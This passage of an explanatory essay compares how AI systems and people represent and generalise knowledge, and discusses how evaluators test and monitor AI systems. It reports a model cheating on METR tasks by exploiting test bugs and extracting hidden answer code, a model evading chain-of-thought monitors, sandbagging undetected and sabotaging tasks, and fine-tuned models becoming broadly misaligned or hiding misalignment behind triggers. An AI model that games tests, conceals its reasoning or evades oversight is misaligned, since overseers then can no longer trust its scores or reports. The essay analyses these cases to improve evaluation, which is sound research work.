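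The last column weakens that conclusion. It compares the models with 502 other people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning, and by this measure the transformers did nearly as well as the model with roles. The ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest this is because rating two sentences side by side differs too much from reading them one at a time. But if people's judgements of meaning do not match the brain data, a model's failure to match that data is weak evidence that it represents meaning differently from people.

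When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, so the results also don't show that language models miss the difference between the cameraman and the director. GPT-4 had also supplied the roles for the model in the last row. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found a likely explanation in four other language models. The overall similarity between a model's representations of two sentences did not reflect who did what, but some attention heads, which are small parts of a transformer that each select information from the text, captured it reliably. RSA on a model's whole representation can therefore miss information that only a few parts carry.

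### Strong signals and important ones

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem can be. It describes a small network trained to report two features of its input. One was easy, needing only a weighted sum, and the other needed a more complicated calculation. The network learned both perfectly and reported both in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activity just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%.

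RSA depends on the distances between representations, and a feature with ten times the variance of another contributes ten times as much to the average squared distance. As a result, the network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

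The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the researchers taught the hard feature first. The other cause is that two networks can compute the same complicated feature with different intermediate steps, which produce different patterns of activity.

If brains have a similar bias, two people could also have similar brain activity because they share the easy features, and the comparison would miss the more complicated parts of their thinking. A model could then match a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does and still lack something important. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim to know whether brains have this bias.

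Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone who inspected the encrypted numbers would see no trace of the original quantities, even though the calculation is correct. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why brains and networks tend to use simpler representations.

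### Brain-like attention heads on pattern puzzles

Researchers can test directly whether the most brain-like parts of a network are the ones it needs. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this for 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They used recordings from an earlier experiment in which people completed sequences of icons. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the next icon is B. The experimenters tracked participants' eye movements and used electrodes on the scalp to record their brains' electrical activity (EEG). The models solved the same eight patterns, with words or symbols in place of the icons.

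Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head three scores. The brain score was the RSA correlation between the head's table of differences among the eight patterns and the same kind of table from electrodes over the front of the brain. The patching score measured how much copying the head's activity into a run with a scrambled pattern raised the probability of the right answer. The concept score measured whether the head represented a pattern the same way when the format changed, for instance from English to German words.

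Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then switched off heads in order of each score, starting with the highest, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads switched off first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
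| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The damage in the first row is expected, because the patching score selects heads for their effect on the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, switching off 125 of the 5,120 heads in order of patching score lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the most brain-like heads did less than a third as much damage at its worst, with about twice as many heads off. It still did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so brain-like heads did contribute something.

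Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. Repetition heads attended to symbols that occur several times, and removing them moderately reduced performance. Novelty heads attended to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People tended to look at the same symbol, and novelty heads matched human gaze in all 17 models. Yet removing novelty heads usually reduced performance less than removing heads at random. Llama still solved 63.5% of the puzzles with 800 novelty heads removed, but typically solved less than 50% with 800 random heads removed.

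The ablation results are evidence against the models solving the puzzles by finding the unusual symbol, although the matching gaze alone might suggest that both people and models do this. It remains unclear whether people do. In five of the eight patterns the unusual symbol is also the answer, so people may look at it because it stands out or because they have worked out that it comes next.

The study's measure of brain activity was narrow. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and the recordings began whenever a person's eyes settled on an icon, so they partly reflect looking rather than reasoning. Heads that match the recordings may therefore be involved in reading the sequence. When the researchers switched some heads off, others may also have compensated, which would make the disabled heads seem less important than they were.

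### What alignment can still predict

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Pinier and colleagues cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected units in language models by their response to language, as neuroscientists do to find language regions in the brain. These units were more brain-like than random ones and important for the models' performance. Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain activity badly, and the models then did worse on other tasks. Neither study ranked heads by their match with brain activity on a particular task, so their results and those of the EEG study can all be correct.

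Despite their warnings, Lampinen and colleagues consider these comparisons useful. The easy features that dominate a representation affect behaviour, and two networks that share them perform some of the same computations. Brains and networks may also become similar because only some solutions are efficient or easy to learn. If so, studying what they have in common could reveal what makes those solutions efficient or easy to learn.

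The strongest support for this view is the retraining study, which Lampinen also co-wrote. The researchers changed how models organised pictures, and the models became better at learning from one example and at handling unfamiliar pictures. But the retraining changed millions of similarities at once, so we can't tell which ones helped. Researchers could find out by retraining one model only on comparisons between broad categories and another only on comparisons within a category, then giving both the same new tasks.

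## What the differences mean for predicting, testing and controlling AI systems

People who use, test or oversee an AI system usually can't see how it solves a problem, so they rely on what they know about people. A user who gets one good answer expects good answers to similar questions. A tester treats a score as a measure of an ability, and an overseer reads a model's written reasoning as an account of its steps. A developer expects training on one subject to affect mainly that subject. These inferences often work for people, but for AI systems each depends on assumptions that need checking.

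### Expecting the next answer

An employer who sees an applicant solve a calculus problem can safely infer that the applicant knows arithmetic, because people learn arithmetic first and need it for calculus. Making the same inference about an AI model requires assuming that its abilities depend on one another as people's do.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) examined what happens when people choose a model's tasks in this way. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, yet it can do worse in practice. If a user sees it solve a hard calculus problem and then gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 67% right. The first model gets 100% if its user gives it only arithmetic.

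To find out how people generalise, the researchers showed them a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. People then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would.

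BERT's success shows that people generalise systematically. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A program that used only whether the model's first answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

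In some cases, people raised their estimates for a second question after seeing a correct answer to the first, but Llama-2 70B got only the first one right. For example, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match but failed an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's estimates fitted the models' answers. If b is the estimated chance that the model will answer correctly, the score for one question is:

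score = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems at least 50% likely to be right, and a value of 99 suits a user who requires 99%. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect match scores 1.

With α = 1, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest (0.466). With α = 99, which penalizes mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 had the lowest score (0.379) and Alpaca the highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident in the models.

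The evidence for this reversal is weak. The scores differ by at most 0.013, and they are based on 500 pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions of people's estimates instead of the estimates themselves. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. The results therefore mean that people's predicted confidence on those questions averaged slightly over 60% for every model. A user who demands 99% confidence would usually not have relied on any of the models. The study gives better evidence that people overestimate models in general than that they overestimate the best models most.

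Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace such errors to people's sense of what is difficult. In their experiments, people treated an AI system's failure at a task people find easy, or its success at one they find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. This can lead them to reject a useful system or trust a poor one. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes Vafa and colleagues' study as showing that people predict other people's performance well and models' performance poorly. However, Vafa and colleagues' main results cover only models, so they don't show how large the difference is.

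Researchers who use language models in place of human participants face the same problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's, researchers may expect the model to generalise as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this expectation with reworded moral scenarios. After the rewording, the models' answers did not consistently follow people's, although Centaur and Llama 3.1 70B matched people better than two OpenAI models did.

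The best reply is that people and models both change. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to shift as they gain experience, and the eight models they tested are now old. Newer models may have fewer gaps of this kind, but if the gaps become rare, users will have fewer chances to learn where they are. It is safer to test the model on a sample of the tasks it will do. Knowing the model's strategy helps in choosing that sample. In the ConceptARC puzzle, for example, the rows Claude would get wrong could be predicted from its stated rule.

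### One model with three scores

A score supports a claim about an ability only if getting the score required that ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, found that for this reason it could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable score.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model can run. GPT-5.6 Sol often improved its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow, both of which METR counts as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model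 it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these tasks as on similar ones |
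| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – | Cheating requires the same ability as solving the task |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people eight hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves out the tasks where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

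METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle estimate reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Using either of the other two estimates would make the comparison very different.

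Testers have to decide which ability they want to measure before they decide what counts as cheating. Exploiting a test takes skill, so giving no credit for it underestimates the model's ability to find security flaws. But it doesn't underestimate how much ordinary programming a company can delegate to the model, because most programming jobs have no hidden answer to extract.

A strategy is not cheating just because no person would use it, as with Claude's way of adding. Testers can check whether a model depends on a flaw in the test by fixing the flaw and running the model again. If the model still succeeds, it can solve the task without the flaw.

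METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. A clearer instruction might therefore change the score without any change in the model's abilities. Counting every detected cheating attempt as a failure is cautious, but the estimate could still be too high if METR missed some cheating.

Without a reliable time horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. These suggested that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This conclusion depends partly on information from the developer, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

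METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in incidents is therefore reassuring only to the extent that overseers can follow what a model is doing.

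### When written reasoning is evidence

Overseers often rely on a model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. This text is good evidence of how the model solved a problem if the model needed it to reach the answer. Researchers can test this by preventing the model from writing the text, or by changing a step in it. If the answer stays the same in both cases, the model probably reached it another way. For example, Claude added two numbers by one method and then described a different one, carrying the 1. This kind of oversight works best on long problems with many steps that depend on one another, because a model is less likely to solve them without writing.

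Even a model that needs its written steps can leave out what an overseer most wants to know. A model that plans to copy a hidden answer might write down where the file is but not that copying is forbidden. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, which it defines, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, by how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. This standard is less demanding than a complete account of the model's procedure, but it is enough for catching misbehaviour.

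A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out assigned sabotage tasks undetected.

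Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a disadvantage for an overseer, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to hide something, though the article treats the increase as an improvement.

OpenAI gives several reasons for caution about these results. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning need not reveal it. However, OpenAI's report, as quoted by The Stack, found lower monitorability at most output lengths, so the decline does not seem to affect only short answers.

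OpenAI also says that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is only as reliable as the monitor. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model whose reasoning revealed less misbehaviour would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Checks based only on the model's actions would avoid this problem.

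The decline matters most when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs. A monitor that catches 90 of these misses 10, while one that catches 40 misses 60. An incriminating passage found by the weaker monitor is still useful evidence, but the runs that monitor doesn't flag include six times as many cases of misbehavior.

Changes in network design could weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a model can do more computation without producing any text. The experimental model in the glow-stick example worked in a similar way. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. It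 is unclear how much the design contributed to the decline in Astra's monitorability.

Developers can also damage monitoring through training. If they penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing about it while continuing to misbehave. METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing models that do not depend on reading the chain of thought.

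### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A person who learns to write insecure code would not normally start giving dangerous advice about other things.

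In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether fine-tuning itself could have caused the change, whatever the content of the answers. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and trained a control version on correct answers to the same questions. Wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not.

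Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so damage to safety training cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Training on ways to cheat at real programming tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Rewarding the kind of cheating that METR observed could therefore encourage these behaviors as well as distort a score.

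Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied stricter controls to eight models with public weights and 13 training data sets. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, because a model that writes harmful software after training on insecure code has not generalised to a new subject. They also checked whether the models had simply become less coherent or less capable. Twelve of the 13 data sets had a control version with the same questions but harmless answers, and models trained on these controls showed almost no misalignment.

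The study also measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A single rate doesn't show these differences, just as an accuracy score doesn't show which items a learner gets wrong.

### Character or similarity?

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a change of persona, the kind of character whose answers the model imitates. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened these features one at a time in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned models. One feature, which they associate with a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment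 when strengthened and reducing it when weakened.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did.

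Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, the test questions closest to the training data tended to get the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

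The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between individual answers, and they reported the result from the network layer where the correlation was strongest. For three of their four sets of training data, the questions closest to the data also tended to be more open-ended, which may give a model more room for malicious answers. The fourth set, insecure code, did not show this pattern, so open-endedness cannot explain all the results. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning can help predict its later answers.

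Three other results from Li and colleagues count against a complete change of character. First, bad advice caused much more misalignment when written as ordinary conversation than as computer code with the same content, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Second, when the researchers told a model to act as an evil character, its answers showed no relationship with distance from the training data. Third, they found no single direction of activity that accounted for misalignment in all models. A model trained on bad medical advice became more misaligned when they removed a direction found after training on insecure code.

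The two explanations may describe different parts of the same process. A persona feature could produce the malicious answers, while similarity to the training data could determine which questions activate it. Vetter and colleagues found that stories and question-and-answer pairs have different effects, which fits Li and colleagues' results on format. But the steering experiments provide causal evidence for particular features, whereas researchers have so far used distance from the training data only to predict behaviour. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

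These experiments show that developers cannot assume the effects of training will stay within the intended subject. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that people would generalise differently from the same lessons.

### Remedies that work or only seem to

Some misaligned models are easy to correct. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless training examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. They also found that the toxic persona feature could sometimes reveal the problem before misaligned answers appeared in ordinary tests, which could give developers an early warning.

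The evidence on preventing emergent misalignment is less encouraging. Domingues and colleagues report that restricting how much a model can change during fine-tuning reduces it but does not eliminate it. Other methods only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when something in the context triggers the misaligned behavior. A test that finds no misalignment may therefore show only how the model behaves under the test conditions, not what it has learned.

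If misalignment is strongest near the training data, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, developers should test a repaired model on questions that resemble those data in form as well as on general ones. They should also confirm that a remedy developed for one model works on another, because removing the wrong direction of activity made misalignment worse.

### Would more human-like systems be safer?

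If AI systems generalised as people do, users could predict them better and narrow training might have fewer unexpected effects. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that the human brain is a good model for AI because people are the only known generally intelligent agents. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate, and we have long experience of dealing with human intelligence. The paper considers ways to transfer these qualities to AI, such as training systems on brain recordings or working out which goals guide the brain's learning.

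There is some evidence for this approach. The vision models retrained on human similarity judgements became better at learning from one example and at handling unfamiliar pictures. A system that recognises objects more reliably is safer in some uses, such as driving, but better perception would not stop it from cheating on a test or misleading an overseer.

People are also an unreliable standard for safety. They deceive one another, fight wars and favour their own groups. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge this and propose copying only selected qualities, such as robust perception and cooperation. But useful and harmful behaviour can depend on the same ability. Understanding what others believe, for example, helps people both cooperate and lie. To copy selectively, researchers would need to know which mechanisms produce which behaviour, and they don't yet fully understand even how language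 models add two small numbers.

A system can also behave like people without having a human-like mechanism. A model can match human answers until someone rewords the questions, and removing the most brain-like attention heads hurt models' performance on pattern puzzles relatively little. Partly resembling people may even make a system harder to predict. If it talks and usually answers as a person would, users have more reason to apply expectations that work for people, and those expectations will mislead them wherever the system differs from people. The models in CogGym still differed from people in most of the experiments.

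Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, propose that people and AI systems work together and make up for each other's weaknesses. People are good at learning from a few examples and combining familiar ideas, while statistical systems are good at handling large amounts of complex data. A system that worked exactly as people do would lose much of this advantage.

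For such teamwork, Ilievski and colleagues think it is generally enough for people and machines to reach compatible results, even if their procedures differ. The procedure becomes important when they disagree. If a system identifies one type of tumour and a doctor another, the doctor needs to know which features the system relied on to decide who is more likely to be wrong. It may therefore be more useful for people and machines to share a vocabulary for explaining decisions than to make decisions in the same way. However, Ilievski and colleagues cite evidence that in many areas, teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone.

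An unfamiliar strategy can also be safe. Nanda's small network adds in a way that no person would, but researchers understand most of its method and can check every possible sum. A more human-like network that sometimes failed to carry would be less reliable. However, nobody can test a general-purpose language model on every input, and human-like behaviour at least gives people a basis for guessing what it will do in new cases. That is a good reason to copy a particular human quality when experiments show that it makes a system more reliable in the relevant situations, but not to trust a system because it seems human.

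### What evaluators should report

An evaluator who publishes only a score leaves readers to guess how the system achieved it. Besides the exact model and the test conditions in the earlier checklist, a useful report would include:

- The methods that count as cheating, decided before the test.
- The score under each reasonable scoring rule, its margin of error and the number of answers affected by the choice.
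- The strategies that fit the answers, the diagnostic items that ruled out others, and the alternatives that remain.
- For written reasoning, whether changing a step changed the answer, and how often monitors missed known misbehaviour.
- For a fine-tuned model, its behaviour outside the training subject, broken down by type and compared with a matched control.
- Any influence the developer had over the test or its publication.

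Reporting only "a time horizon of 11.3 hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been misleading. METR's report gives all three estimates, describes the cheating and explains why none of the numbers is reliable. A company deciding whether to give the model a two-day programming job can't tell from the report whether the model will succeed, but it learns that it should check how the model did the work as well as whether the final program passes its tests.
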